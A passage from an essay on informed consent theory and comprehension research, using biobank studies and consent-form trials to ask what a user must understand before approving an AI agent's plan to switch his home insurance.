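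This standard is low, and Millum and Bromwich discuss a case in which it seems too low. Billy has epilepsy and is joining an early trial of a device that surgeons implant in the brain. The doctor explains the trial properly, but Billy stares out of the window, barely skims the form and asks nothing. He knows that surgeons will open his skull and put something in, so he may well have met all three conditions. Millum and Bromwich still think it would probably be wrong to enrol him, because researchers also have a duty to help people make good decisions, and that duty becomes more demanding as the stakes rise. A researcher who neglected it would treat Billy badly without violating his right over his own body.

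Millum and Bromwich use the same duty to answer an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A doctor who has given an excellent explanation, but then finds that the patient has misunderstood a crucial risk, should try again. The reason can't be to prevent fraud, since the doctor hasn't deceived anyone. They can say that she owes the patient another try for the patient's sake, though this means control explains only part of what people expect from informed consent.

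### Dougherty's account

In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty (2020) thinks that Millum and Bromwich overemphasize control. He imagines a professor who writes a sloppy course description. Students can fairly complain that this negligence influenced their choice of course, although the professor neither controlled nor deceived them.

He proposes that anyone who asks for consent owes the other person reasonable help in deciding. If the person consents because that help was missing, the asker can't use the consent as a justification. For example, if a physician doesn't tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile, and the patient would have refused had he known, the signed consent form doesn't justify the operation. But a researcher who gave a radium enema in 1900 didn't have to disclose dangers that nobody had discovered, while one who gave it in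 2000 would have had to disclose them.

Dougherty thinks that consent can be invalid even when a person has been given reasonable help to understand but still doesn't. In his example, a refugee is trapped in a damaged shelter. A medic can pull the refugee out, with a 50% risk of paralysis. Waiting for engineers would allow a safe rescue but carries a 10% chance that the shelter collapses first and kills the refugee. The medic could also prop up the structure, which would crush the refugee's foot. They share no language, so the medic can only mime pulling the refugee out, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

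The consent looks valid by Millum and Bromwich's conditions, because the medic has hidden nothing and the refugee knows what the medic is about to do. Dougherty says it is invalid because the refugee doesn't know about the paralysis or the alternatives. The medic may still act, but must go by the refugee's best interests, as with an unconscious patient. Dougherty concludes that valid consent requires understanding the major risks and benefits and the alternatives, but not every minor side effect or the purpose of a study.

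Part of this dispute may be about terminology. Millum and Bromwich would presumably also want the medic to think about the refugee's interests, and would call that a duty of care. The difference matters more afterwards, when someone has to justify what happened, because if the consent was invalid, the medic needs a justification other than the thumbs-up.

Dougherty's condition is also vague. He says that a person must be in a "sufficiently favorable position" to choose, and that the right threshold strikes a balance between protecting people and letting them do worthwhile things together. In the University at Buffalo's online discussion of Dougherty's paper, Stephen Kershnar asks what sets the threshold and suspects that an appeal to what is reasonable would be circular. Another commenter objects that consent is surely valid when doctors are innocently ignorant of a risk. Dougherty has a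 partial answer, since he words the principle to apply only when the person asking *knows* that the other is badly placed, but he omits that qualification from his closing summary.

### Three versions of the insurance switch

The man's approval can go wrong in different ways. He might skim past the flood exclusion and assume the new policy gives the same cover at a lower price. Or he might notice the exclusion, but neither he nor the agent knows that his street is likely to flood. Or the agent might have found a map marking his street as high-risk, but the prompt didn't include it.

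| Position | He thinks the cover is the same | Nobody knows that the street floods | The prompt left out the flood map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard view | Invalid | Valid only if he needn't understand risks that the agent doesn't know about | Invalid |
| Sreenivasan | Invalid, unless an independent check found the switch good for him | The same | Invalid, because a relevant fact was missing |
| Millum and Bromwich | Invalid, if losing flood cover is part of what he is agreeing to | Valid | Invalid, if the omission controlled his choice |
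| Dougherty | Invalid, if flood cover is a major matter for him | Probably valid | Invalid, if he said yes because of the omission |

The most doubtful entry is Millum and Bromwich's verdict on the man who thinks the cover is the same, because the flood exclusion looks like a risk and they don't require people to understand risks. But the line between an act and its risks is less clear in insurance than in medicine. A needle is distinct from the infection it may cause, whereas an insurance policy consists of promises about what the insurer will pay for. If his old policy gave him the right to claim for floods, the switch ends that right tonight. Millum and Bromwich want people to understand how their consent changes their rights, so he needs to know about the exclusion, but not how likely his street is to flood.

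On that reading, a man's approval is normally invalid under all four positions if he thinks he is keeping the same cover. Their defenders disagree about almost everything else, so their agreement here is fairly strong support for the modest standard that he must know what he is giving up.

### How finely the action must be described

Any act can be described accurately in countless ways. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, point out that a blood draw can be described as "doing something to someone's body" or as a steel cylinder touching the skin at 15:04. They argue that consent requires the description that shows what the other person will be allowed to do.

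Their hardest example is a muscle biopsy. A doctor asks Vincent whether she may insert a needle into his arm, and he agrees, picturing the thin kind used for blood tests. She means a much wider one. The form describes it accurately, but he hasn't looked, and he would have refused if he had. If Vincent took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he has consented to the wide one, even if it comes as a nasty surprise. If he took it to mean only the thin kind, and she meant only the wide kind, he has consented to neither. Consent covers only what falls within the meaning they share, and context settles much of that meaning, for example by ruling out gramophone needles.

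This helps with plan approvals. If the man took "find cheaper providers" to mean the same cover for less money, he didn't approve the policy without flood cover, even though the plan's literal wording allows it.

It also suggests that a plan has to mention the steps that change someone's rights. The whole task might take an agent forty steps, but most of them, such as opening web pages and comparing prices, change nobody's rights. Perhaps three do: sending his address and claims history to insurers, buying the new policy and ending the old one. A plan that described those three properly would tell him more about what he was permitting than a complete list of forty. He would still need to see the three together, since steps that look harmless individually can be harmful in combination.

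A click doesn't show what the person took the words to mean, and he may never have decided. Millum and Bromwich accept that sometimes only further inquiry will show whether two people understood each other, and that someone can act blamelessly on consent that turns out to be invalid. They discuss Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer's example of a woman who agrees to lend her lawn blower because she misheard "blower" as "mower". The borrower has done nothing wrong by taking it, but if he had asked to *keep* it, she would have cause to ask for it back. Similarly, an agent's developer might be blameless for a misunderstanding, and the man might still have good reason to want his old policy reinstated.

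Agents also take steps that nobody listed in advance, for example when a website fails or an offer expires. Dougherty describes a nurse who tells a patient that a doctor will pass a tube into his stomach to take a biopsy. The patient wrongly insists that the tube is for a camera, but says that he is happy with either. His consent to the biopsy is valid even though he doesn't believe he will have one, because he can picture both procedures and has permitted both. By the same reasoning, a person can approve a branching plan ("switch to this insurer, or to that one if the first refuses") as long as he can picture each branch.

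In the other case, Taylor asks to do something surprising to Cameron, and Cameron agrees. If the surprise were a punch, Cameron could fairly object that the agreement didn't cover it. People who agree to a surprise have a rough range of actions in mind and permit only those. In Dougherty's harder version, Taylor strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm so that the fingers curl, which Cameron had no idea was possible. Dougherty leans towards saying that Cameron has not consented to this, but he calls the question "delicately balanced" and allows that the act might be permissible anyway because Cameron wanted a new experience.

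A person who tells an agent to do whatever it takes has probably permitted the ordinary ways of doing the job, but it is doubtful that he has permitted a method he couldn't have imagined. Medical research has a similar problem with broad consent, in which people agree to unspecified future uses of their data or samples. *A blank check or a global public good?* reports that members of ethics committees in Colombia said patients often can't tell how far such consent extends. For agents, a fairly easy remedy is to stop and ask when an unlisted step would change the person's rights.

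### When the agent has missed a risk

Millum and Bromwich's rule covers only facts that whoever asks for consent knows. Whether software knows anything is debatable, but we can sensibly ask what information an agent had or could easily have obtained.

The new insurer might collapse next spring for reasons that no one can foresee today. This resembles the case of the drug with undiscovered risks, and the man's consent is still valid as long as the prompt didn't imply that nothing could go wrong.

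Perhaps more often, the agent won't have checked for a danger, such as a flood risk that a public map would have shown in seconds. Millum and Bromwich consider a researcher who misses a known risk because she hasn't kept up with the journals. They say she has failed in a professional duty, but the consent she obtains can still be valid, because nobody can control a decision by withholding information they don't have. Bromwich and Millum make an exception for researchers who choose not to find out. Dougherty's duty to help covers whatever the asker can reasonably be expected to be aware of, so on his account a failure to check could itself invalidate the consent.

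Dougherty's rule suits agents better. No doctor can read every paper, but an agent can look up an address with almost no effort. If the only facts that counted were those an agent had looked up, developers would have a reason to build agents that checked as little as possible.

An agent might also find the map but fail to pass it on because the summary in the prompt left it out. Bromwich and Millum define fraudulent disclosure as *voluntary* withholding, and here no person chose to hide anything, so it is hard to say who controlled the man's decision. Dougherty's sloppy professor is a closer match to this case. Dougherty also counts disclosure by the institution behind the person who asks for consent, which for an agent would naturally be the company that runs it.

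When an agent can't rule out a risk, it can at least say so. Bromwich and Millum discuss a researcher who must keep certain facts confidential. They think she should tell people that she is withholding something, so that those people can decide whether to go ahead without knowing it. Similarly, an agent asking for approval could say that it has not checked whether the street floods. A general warning about unknown risks would be much less useful, since it would apply to every action the agent proposed.

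On Dougherty's view, even a specific warning may not be enough for valid consent. He thinks people can accept a risk whose nature they don't understand if they know roughly how likely and how bad it is, as when a doctor conveys that an operation has a large chance of minor side effects. If the flood risk hasn't been checked, the man doesn't know how likely a flood is, and the damage could be enormous. Dougherty's medic had to act because waiting might have been fatal, but the agent can usually wait. The man is no worse off than before as long as the old policy stays in force, so an agent that can't get valid consent should leave the policy alone.

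### Waiving information and trusting the agent

The man may not want to know any of this. Patients often don't, and Bromwich and Millum think such patients can still give valid consent.

Bromwich and Millum give the example of Gabriel, who has joined half a dozen trials at the same medical centre over a decade. An arthritis specialist he knows well gives him a consent form for a new study. He stops reading after a couple of paragraphs and tells her that he trusts her judgement better than his own, although she is willing to explain everything and he is able to follow. Bromwich and Millum see nothing wrong with enrolling him, because he declined a fair opportunity to understand the study. Another of their examples, Dawn, behaves less admirably. She likes the sound of an asthma study that offers free medication and up to $260, but she gets bored with the form within two minutes and stops reading.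 She then tells the researcher that it all seems straightforward. Her consent may be valid too, although she has made a bad decision more likely.

On the standard view, Dawn's consent is invalid, and so presumably is Gabriel's. Dougherty takes a middle position. He thinks people who tick a box without reading terms of reasonable length take responsibility for their ignorance, and that the same holds for many medical facts. But he thinks nobody can take responsibility for not knowing that a major risk or an alternative exists. Gabriel could skip hearing about minor side effects, but he would have to hear about any serious danger.

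People can waive information only if they know they are missing it. In *All you Need is Trust?*, which looks at genomic research in the Colombo district of Sri Lanka, some participants said they had agreed to take part knowing that they didn't fully understand the study. Others were mistaken about how they would benefit. Only the first group could have waived the information they lacked. Someone who clicks "Allow" out of habit, without noticing that there was anything to read, hasn't waived information either.

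The man could also understand the flood exclusion without believing that it matters in his case. *Premature consent and patient duties* examines an argument by the philosopher Davis, who distinguishes having been informed of something from *being* informed of it, which also requires believing it. Doctors normally fulfil their duty once the patient understands. But the paper allows that some facts, such as the risks of a trial, may matter so much that failing to believe them is a problem. Losing cover for the house is plausibly one of these facts.

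Some reasons for handing a decision over to someone else are better than others. Many of the women in *Participation in environmental health research by placenta donation* signed without reading the material. They trusted the researcher in front of them and also trusted ethical guidelines to protect them. The guidelines are the better reason, because they constrain researchers, likeable or not. An agent's confident, well-written prompt is probably a worse guide to whether to trust it than meeting a researcher in person.

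Gabriel's trust is reasonable because he has long experience of this centre doing this kind of work, and because his doctor has professional duties to him and would answer his questions. (Bromwich and Millum also stipulate that she deserves his trust.) The retired man's agent may have renewed his library books faultlessly for a year, but that is hardly any evidence that it can compare insurance policies. To trust it reasonably with that choice, he would need a record of similar decisions, preferably checked by somebody other than the seller. He would also need to know whether the company behind the agent earns a commission from the new insurer, and to be able to ask a question and get an accurate answer. He could reasonably accept less assurance if he could return to his old policy next week on the same terms.

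Disclosure can support a user's trust even if the user never reads it. Dougherty quotes Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill's remark that a patient may reasonably trust a clinician who "is not trying to hide anything", even if the patient understands little of what the clinician says. Routine disclosure also reassures outsiders. If the full policy and the agent's sources are one click away, a relative or a consumer group can check them for the user.

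He could also waive most of the information and keep the part that matters, by telling the agent to choose the cheapest policy but to warn him before he loses any cover. The agent would then compare the forty policies for him, but it would still have to warn him about losing flood cover.

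## Expert panels and tests that tried to set a pass mark

The requirement that a person know what he is giving up leaves open how to check whether he knows it and what to do if he doesn't. Anyone who applies this requirement to real approvals needs a pass mark, a level of measured understanding below which an approval doesn't count. The most direct attempt to set one concerns biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health data for future research.

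### What 51 experts thought people must understand

*Informed consent for biobanking* (Beskow, Dombeck and colleagues, 2015) describes how, in 2013, a Duke University team recruited 51 experts, including genome scientists, biobank managers, ethicists and people who spoke for research participants. They filled in three online surveys for $200 each, and after each round they saw the group's answers before giving their next ones (the Delphi method). In each survey, they read a model consent form in 16 sections and were asked for the least a person must be able to say about each section, in their own words, for their consent to be valid.

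The instructions asked the experts to imagine a coordinator who compares a volunteer's answer with theirs, goes over the topic again if something is missing, and turns away anyone who still can't give the minimum answer.

The first survey produced 238 facts. The 84 that were each mentioned by at least a fifth of the experts went into the second survey, where support for 51 of them fell. By the third survey, each section had one short statement, and the 47 experts still taking part said whether it represented adequate comprehension. The team had decided beforehand to treat 70% agreement as consensus.

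| What the volunteer had to know | Experts who agreed (of 47) |
|---|---|
| The biobank will ask questions, update the answers and use medical records | 46 (98%) |
| It will keep samples forever unless the volunteer leaves | 46 (98%) |
| There is someone to contact with questions | 46 (98%) |
| Volunteers should not expect to benefit | 45 (96%) |
| The biobank takes many steps to protect privacy | 43 (91%) |
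| Volunteers will get no money from uses of their sample | 43 (91%) |
| The purpose is to store samples and health information for future research | 41 (87%) |
| The biobank may invite volunteers to join other research | 41 (87%) |
| Volunteers can leave, but can't recall samples from studies already under way | 41 (87%) |
| Volunteers should not expect individual results | 40 (85%) |
| Information may go into a database, with a small chance that someone traces it back | 39 (83%) |
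| Nothing about the certificate that limits forced disclosure of personal information | 36 (77%) |
| Someone will draw blood | 35 (74%) |
| Researchers may study the samples but won't receive identifying information | 35 (74%) |
| Someone could get access to the volunteer's information | 33 (70%) |
| A law forbids discrimination based on the information | 28 (60%) |

Only the last topic, a US law against genetic discrimination, missed the threshold. Some experts doubted that the law was very useful, and some thought that anyone required to know about it should also know its gaps.

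The risk statement passed with no votes to spare. Of the 14 experts who rejected it, 11 thought it required too little. In the second survey, 49% had wanted volunteers to know that someone might use the information against them, but the final statement mentions only access. The panel therefore agreed least on the topic that probably matters most to a volunteer's interests.

The final question was also slightly ambiguous. An expert could agree that a statement was adequate while suspecting that someone who knew less could still give valid consent. The votes are therefore better evidence that this knowledge is sufficient for valid consent than that it is necessary.

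### The public takes the test

In *Improving biobank consent comprehension*, Beskow, Lin and colleagues (2017) turned the statements into 21 true/false questions and gave them to a national online sample. They randomly assigned participants to a traditional or a simplified consent form. Anyone who got a question wrong reread that part of the form and answered another question on the same topic. The pass mark was 100%.

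The team weighted the sample to represent English-speaking American adults. The average score was 83%, and only 20% of people got everything right, apparently on the first attempt. After the review and retest, about a third still had at least one wrong answer. Retesting raised scores at every level of education, but people with the least education still struggled, and the simpler form didn't significantly help them.

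The 20% with perfect scores also provide a rough check on the earlier estimates of how many trial participants understood everything. The average score was 83%, so if answers to the 21 questions had been independent, at most 2% of people would have scored perfectly. The actual share was ten times that, so correct answers cluster in the same people.

Those participants had a fresh form in front of them and were not waiting to see a doctor. In *Incorporating Biobank Consent into a Healthcare Setting*, Kasperbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2020) tested patients who had joined a biobank while waiting for an appointment or a blood test. They used a shorter version of the test, keeping 11 of the 21 questions, on topics that the expert panel thought people must know. The 114 patients in the first phase got 53% right, and nobody had a perfect score. The researchers then added six bullet points to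 the form covering things patients had missed, but the 144 new patients they tested also got 53% right, again with no perfect scores.

Requiring every answer to be correct would have excluded all 258 of those patients. The comparison with the online test isn't quite fair, because most patients answered some days after enrolling, and they could choose "I don't know", which the researchers counted as not understanding. But the result suggests that cutting a test down to its essential questions may not be enough to make such a requirement workable.

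### The experts reconsider

Beskow and Weinfurt (2019), in *Exploring understanding of "understanding"*, went back to the panel with the failure rate for each question and asked what should happen to people who had got it wrong twice. The panel still considered many of the questions important. On other questions there was no longer a consensus, because more than 30% of the experts now said that people who failed should be allowed to enrol anyway. Many experts chose further review, which Beskow and Weinfurt suspect was sometimes a way to postpone the decision.

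The researchers then interviewed about half the panel. "We all kinda backed down," one member said. Another thought people had assumed everyone would pass with such a short list. More than three-quarters of the interviewees supported having some minimum, and about two-thirds of those wanted a consequence for not meeting it. Yet about half of all the interviewees would have let people enrol even if they failed.

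They disagreed about individual topics as well:

- **Blood draw.** One expert said that nobody should put a needle into a person who doesn't realise it is coming. Another would explain again and then go ahead, because the risk is so small.
- **Benefits.** One thought this hardly mattered, since there aren't any. Another said that people feel most betrayed when a benefit they expected never comes.
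- **Privacy.** One would screen out anybody who believed their privacy was absolute. Another wasn't very worried, because biobanks protect data well.
- **Leaving.** One called it a flagrant violation of the purpose of consent to enrol someone who didn't know they could leave. Another was satisfied if people knew that much and had missed the part about samples already in use.

Some who would enrol people despite a failed test appealed to autonomy. They didn't think it was their place to overrule a competent adult who says he has heard enough. Others pointed to the value of the research, or to protections such as ethics review. In *Informed Consent in Translational Genomics*, Burke, Beskow and colleagues (2018) make the related argument that consent isn't sufficient without trustworthy governance, because nobody can list a sample's future uses in advance. Participants depend on whoever approves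 those uses, so they could at least learn how that approval works.

On the other side, one ethicist said that if researchers are going to get consent, "it ought to mean something". Another panel member worried that volunteers who had misunderstood the project would spread the mistake in their communities.

Low risk doesn't fully explain the panel's leniency. When Beskow and Weinfurt asked about a late-stage trial of a new cancer drug, all the interviewees thought understanding mattered more in that trial, but nearly all kept their earlier view on whether to exclude people who lacked it. One of the few who changed their minds said patients must understand side effects that could kill them.

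The failure rates seem to have made the experts picture a willing person being sent home over one particular question, and for some questions they found that they didn't believe in the rule they had voted for. The panel didn't give up on every item, which suggests that it wasn't simply lowering the bar because too many people were falling below it. High failure rates alone would be a poor argument against a requirement's validity, and a few interviewees said the rates were irrelevant to what people must understand.

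The article drew 13 published responses, with titles ranging from "Ignorance Isn't Bliss" to "Rejecting 'Understanding'". Beskow and Weinfurt themselves suggest that understanding may be better seen as an aspiration than as a requirement, which was Sreenivasan's position. In an accompanying editorial, Wieten, Blythe and Magnus agree. They think part of the value of consent lies in treating someone as worth explaining things to, even if the explanation doesn't fully succeed. They trace the idea to Henry Beecher, who wrote in 1966 that fully informed consent might be unobtainable but that researchers must strive for it. Consent may also serve other purposes. In one of the responses, Burgess and O'Doherty see it as a way to promote trust. Wieten, Blythe and Magnus note that Dickert and colleagues have identified several functions of consent, including promoting trust, transparency and protecting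 people's welfare.

Beecher could treat consent as a goal because he thought a conscientious and compassionate investigator was a more reliable safeguard. A biobank also has oversight committees. The retired man with the insurance prompt has no investigator, and no committee has looked at his new policy, so the case for tolerating a failed test is weaker for him.

### Choices that change who passes

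A small change to a test, such as to its questions, can change who passes. Participants in the rheumatology study described earlier did well on factual questions and badly on the one that required an inference, so requiring a correct answer to that question would have failed about 65% of them. Questions can also be unfair. In *Improving Translation and Cultural Appropriateness of Spanish-Language Consent Materials for Biobanks*, several people lost a mark for saying that the biobank might benefit their health. They insisted that they were right because the biobank might discover a serious condition and tell them, which can reasonably be called a benefit.

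A test that requires every answer to be right can fail most people, even when they know a lot. In START, a large trial of HIV treatment, participants scored a median of 13 out of 16 on a comprehension test, according to *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*. The top quarter of scores started at 15, so an all-correct rule would have failed roughly three-quarters of participants or more. With a lower pass mark, most people can pass. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* counted five out of seven as adequate, and 86.4% of participants reached it. But a rule that only counts right answers would also pass someone who missed the two most important questions.

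Extra attempts help people learn, but they also make it easier to pass by guessing. Suppose someone taking the 21-question biobank test knows 16 answers and guesses the other five at random. With one attempt at each question, he has a 3% chance of a perfect score. If he gets a second true/false question after each mistake, the chance rises to 24%.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *True/False Comprehension Assessment for Biobanking*, the published version of the test, has a worse problem. Every retest question reverses the correct answer, so someone who ticked "true" every time without reading would get 12 questions right at first and the other nine on the retest, for a final score of 100%. Most people in the national survey can't have been doing this, since it gives a first score of only 57%. Vanderbilt also offers a multiple-choice version with four options per question. Someone who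 guessed five answers on that version would have less than a 2% chance of a perfect score, even with a retest.

Finally, someone has to decide what happens to people who fail. *Health care users' acceptance of broad consent for storage of biological materials*, a study in Uganda, notes that regulations list the topics a consent form should cover but give no guidance on what to do when a volunteer doesn't understand them. Bromwich and Rid (2014), in *Can informed consent to research be adapted to risk?*, say that formal tests before enrolment are not a general requirement, although some researchers use them. The failure rates above therefore estimate how many people a pass mark would exclude, and nobody was turned away. In Vanderbilt's announcement of the panel study, Beskow suggests that teams considering a threshold may first want to find out how many people would meet it.

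### A standard that rises with risk

Bromwich and Rid think researchers should check understanding more carefully as a study gets riskier. For a few blood draws, a clear explanation followed by a yes is enough, unless something suggests the volunteer is confused. For a spinal tap done only for research, the researcher might ask informally why the volunteer is willing to have it. For an early trial of a brain cancer treatment, someone independent of the study might give a formal quiz before accepting consent.

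They argue that people who understand a serious risk are less willing to accept it, so the riskier the study, the more likely it is that a willing volunteer has misunderstood the risk.

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose an agent offers 100 people the insurance switch, and 30 of them miss the flood exclusion. If all 100 live on a hill, perhaps 80% accept, whether or not they noticed the exclusion, so 24 of the 80 acceptances (30%) come from people who missed it. If they all live beside a river, 24 of the 30 who missed it still accept, but perhaps only 20% of the other 70 do. Now 24 of the 38 acceptances (63%) come from people who missed the exclusion. Clicking "Allow" is therefore weaker evidence of understanding in the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

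The argument is weaker when well-informed people would gladly take the risk, for example because the benefit is large. Bromwich and Rid also want more checking when a study's purpose is controversial, as with pig-derived products in a mainly Muslim population, and sometimes when a study is complex.

They answer several objections. One is that a sliding standard weakens consent for low-risk research. They reply that consent always requires the same understanding of the material facts, and that only the amount of checking varies. Another is that the usual theory already adapts to risk, because a reasonable person wouldn't need to hear about trivial risks. They would still require full disclosure and relax only the testing, because a particular volunteer may care about a risk that most people would ignore. A third objection is that quizzes burden researchers. They reply that 40% to 50% of new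 study proposals involve minimal risk, and that many of those could have a shorter consent process. They accept that some valuable high-risk research would be delayed.

The most serious objection for AI agents seems to be that someone has to sort actions by risk. Bromwich and Rid admit that this is difficult even for ethics committees, and recommend clear categories with worked examples. With an agent, the developer or the model would probably do the sorting, in seconds. A system that looked only at money might put the insurance switch in the lowest category because it reduces a bill, so the man would never see a test. Cancelling any kind of protection should probably count as high risk, however much money it saves.

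### A draft test for the insurance switch

A test for the retired man could have five questions. For the calculation, the last column gives a guess at the share of people who would know each answer after reading the prompt once.

| Question | Right answer | Critical? | Assumed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes tonight if you click "Allow"? | The new policy starts and the old one ends | Yes | 90% |
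| If a flood damages the house next month, who pays? | You do | Yes | 80% |
| How will your yearly cost change? | It falls by $380 | No | 90% |
| Can you go back to your old policy tomorrow? | Unknown, because nobody has asked the insurer | No | 70% |
| What happens if you click "Deny"? | Your present policy continues | No | 85% |

The two critical questions cover what he is giving up, which all four philosophical positions discussed earlier normally require him to know. The flood question makes him apply the exclusion to his own house, since he might recognise the words "excludes flood damage" without seeing what they mean for him. The question about going back is also useful because the agent can't mark it without having the answer, so it would have to contact the insurer or admit that it hasn't.

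The next table shows how many people out of 1,000 each rule would turn away, ignoring lucky guesses. The independent and nested cases are the same two extremes as in the earlier estimate for trial participants. The retest rows assume that seeing the right answer and trying a new question fixes half the mistakes on each topic.

| Assumption | All five right | Both critical questions right |
|---|---|---|
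| One attempt, independent | 614 | 280 |
| One attempt, nested | 300 | 200 |
| After a retest, independent | 361 | 145 |
| After a retest, nested | 150 | 100 |

The real figures would probably fall between the independent and nested ones, as they did for the biobank test. In the first row, the all-correct rule stops 334 people who know exactly what they are giving up but got something else wrong, such as the price. Stopping them is hard to justify. The critical-items rule avoids this, but it lets through people who don't know whether they can go back. Dougherty would also want the man to understand his alternatives, and making the question about "Deny" critical raises the figure from 280 to 388.

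The results depend on how hard the flood question is. If it proved as hard as the inferential question in the rheumatology study, at least 650 people would fail on their first attempt under either rule. Guessing also affects the results. Of the 200 people who don't know the answer, about 50 would guess correctly with four options, and about 100 would with a true/false question.

Turning someone away is easier to defend here than at a biobank. The agent can leave the old policy running, and if the offer stays open, each day's delay costs the man about a dollar. The agent could show him the right answer and ask again in different words. If he still got the flood question wrong, it could look for a cheaper policy that keeps flood cover, or suggest that he speak to someone at the insurer. It should not block him permanently, since he is a competent adult deciding about his own house. He could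 still phone the new insurer and buy the policy himself.

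## Randomized trials of ways to improve understanding

Some people who would fail a test on the insurance switch might pass it after a better explanation. Researchers have compared explanations experimentally since at least 1969, when Epstein and Lasagna gave hospital employees either an ordinary consent form or a shorter one. Employees who got the shorter form scored 67% on a comprehension test, compared with 45% for the others. Few later trials have found a gain this large.

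Randomized trials assign people by chance to the new or the usual explanation, so if those given the new one score clearly higher, the explanation is probably the reason.

### Four kinds of help

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed randomized trials, published up to September 2010, of 54 interventions. The tests in these trials had 8 to 80 questions, so the reviewers converted the results to a common scale, the standardized mean difference. This is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary.

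| Method | Interventions | Significant improvement | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | Median gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler or redesigned form | 22 | 9 (41%) | 1.73 (0.99 to 2.47) | 3 points |
| Video, audio or computer presentation | 16 | 5 (31%) | 0.30 (−0.23 to 0.84) | 4 points |
| Longer conversation | 6 | 3 (50%) | 0.53 (0.21 to 0.84) | 10.5 points |
| Test with feedback | 3 | 1 (33%) | Not pooled | 11 points |

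The last column gives the median raw gain, in percentage points, for the 45 comparisons that reported both groups' scores. The other seven interventions were of various types.

The raw scores don't support the pooled effect of 1.73, which makes redesigned forms look like the best method by far. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect that large means the average reader of the new form did better than about 96% of people with the old one. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that would be a gain of 26 points, but no redesigned form in the review raised scores by more than 22. Only 11 of the form studies reported enough data for pooling, and their results varied greatly.

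The pooled effect of a better form on understanding was 2.23 when people only imagined joining a study, but 0.57 in real studies, with a confidence interval that included zero. Only one of the seven forms tested in real studies significantly improved understanding. That trial changed the default rather than the wording, by asking new mothers to opt out of a study instead of opting in.

The figures for longer conversations are also uncertain, because the paper gives a pooled effect of 0.53 in its summary and 1.03 in its results section. Longer conversations are still arguably the most dependable of the four methods, although half of the trials testing them found no significant improvement. None of the methods seemed to make people less satisfied, and enrolment fell in only one trial.

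### Shorter and plainer forms

Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) ran what is probably the best recent trial of consent forms, *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*. They started with a 21-page form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a stroke-prevention trial in 30 countries. For a medium version, they cut repetition, shortened the words and sentences, put the risks in tables and drew timelines of the clinic visits. They based a three-page version on a summary template from the US Food and Drug Administration.

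The researchers randomly assigned 334 American adults to read one of the forms online and imagine that they were patients deciding whether to join. Each page had a timer to encourage people to read it, and nobody could return to an earlier page. Everyone then answered 14 comprehension questions without access to the form.

| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 103 | 107 | 124 |
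| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Estimated reading time | 31 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| US school grade needed to read it | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average comprehension score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Could name the most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomization | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Felt they got all the information they wanted | 85.4% | 79.4% | 78.2% |
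| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |
| Found it too detailed | 26.2% | 3.7% | 9.7% |
| Wanted more about study procedures | 2.9% | 9.3% | 14.5% |
| Likely or very likely to join | 29.1% | 18.7% | 18.6% |

Readers scored significantly higher with the medium form than with either of the others, by about two questions out of 14 over the long form and about one and a half over the short one. They scored about the same with the short form as with the long one in a fifth of the reading time, which is a good result if time is scarce.

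The medium and short forms were almost equally easy to read by the usual formula, which is based on word and sentence length, but their comprehension scores were ten points apart. A low reading grade therefore doesn't guarantee understanding. The short form may have left out details that some people needed to make sense of the rest. How informed people felt was an even worse guide to how much they understood. More than 93% of every group felt well informed, including the long-form group, in which fewer than a third could name the drug's most common risk.

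Emanuel and colleagues changed the wording, length and layout together, so the trial can't show which change helped. They also report that the medium form did not improve comprehension among less educated and minority participants, though it didn't reduce it either. That is disappointing for anyone who hopes plain language will be most helpful to the people who understand least.

Outside these trials, people often read consent material much less carefully. *Interactive Informed Consent* describes an emergency department where a research assistant explained a survey aloud and then offered a two-page form. Only 53% of those who agreed to take part read the form, and most of those readers spent less than a minute on it. People with cancer who are considering a cancer trial have more reason to read, but in two surveys reported in *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer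 trials*, about 40% spent no more than 15 minutes on the material. Another 7% in one survey and 11% in the other didn't read it.

### Pictures, videos and decision aids

The review by Nishimura and colleagues classes very different interventions as "multimedia." One was an ordinary consent form shown on a computer screen, which did not improve comprehension. A narrated slideshow raised comprehension scores from 85% to 91% in a real study, and an interactive presentation raised them from 73% to 82% in a simulated one.

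The most useful result for an approval prompt may come from an online experiment by Tait and colleagues, who compared ways of showing parents the risks and benefits of a study. Parents who saw pictographs, which typically show a risk as a number of coloured figures in a crowd, scored 67%, against 49% for those who read text. Tables did no better than text, at 45%. (Emanuel and colleagues did put risks in tables, but their medium form differed from the original in many other ways.)

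Videos can greatly reduce the time a doctor spends on informed consent. Leicht, Schuetze and colleagues (2026), in *Video‐Assisted Versus Conventional Surgical Informed Consent in Visceral Surgery*, studied 153 patients at a German hospital. For each patient in the video group, a doctor assembled a video from ready-made sequences that matched the planned operation. The patient could watch it as often as they liked, and the doctor then answered questions. For gallbladder removal, the doctor's part took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for an ordinary consent conversation. For bowel surgery, it took 3.3 minutes instead of 11.9.

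It is unclear whether the patients understood as much. Leicht and colleagues didn't test what patients knew, but asked them to rate statements such as "I understood the surgical procedure well", and the median answer was the highest possible in both groups. The trial also wasn't properly randomized, since the hospital alternated between periods of video and ordinary consent. The recorded times covered only the time with the doctor and left out the time patients spent watching the video.

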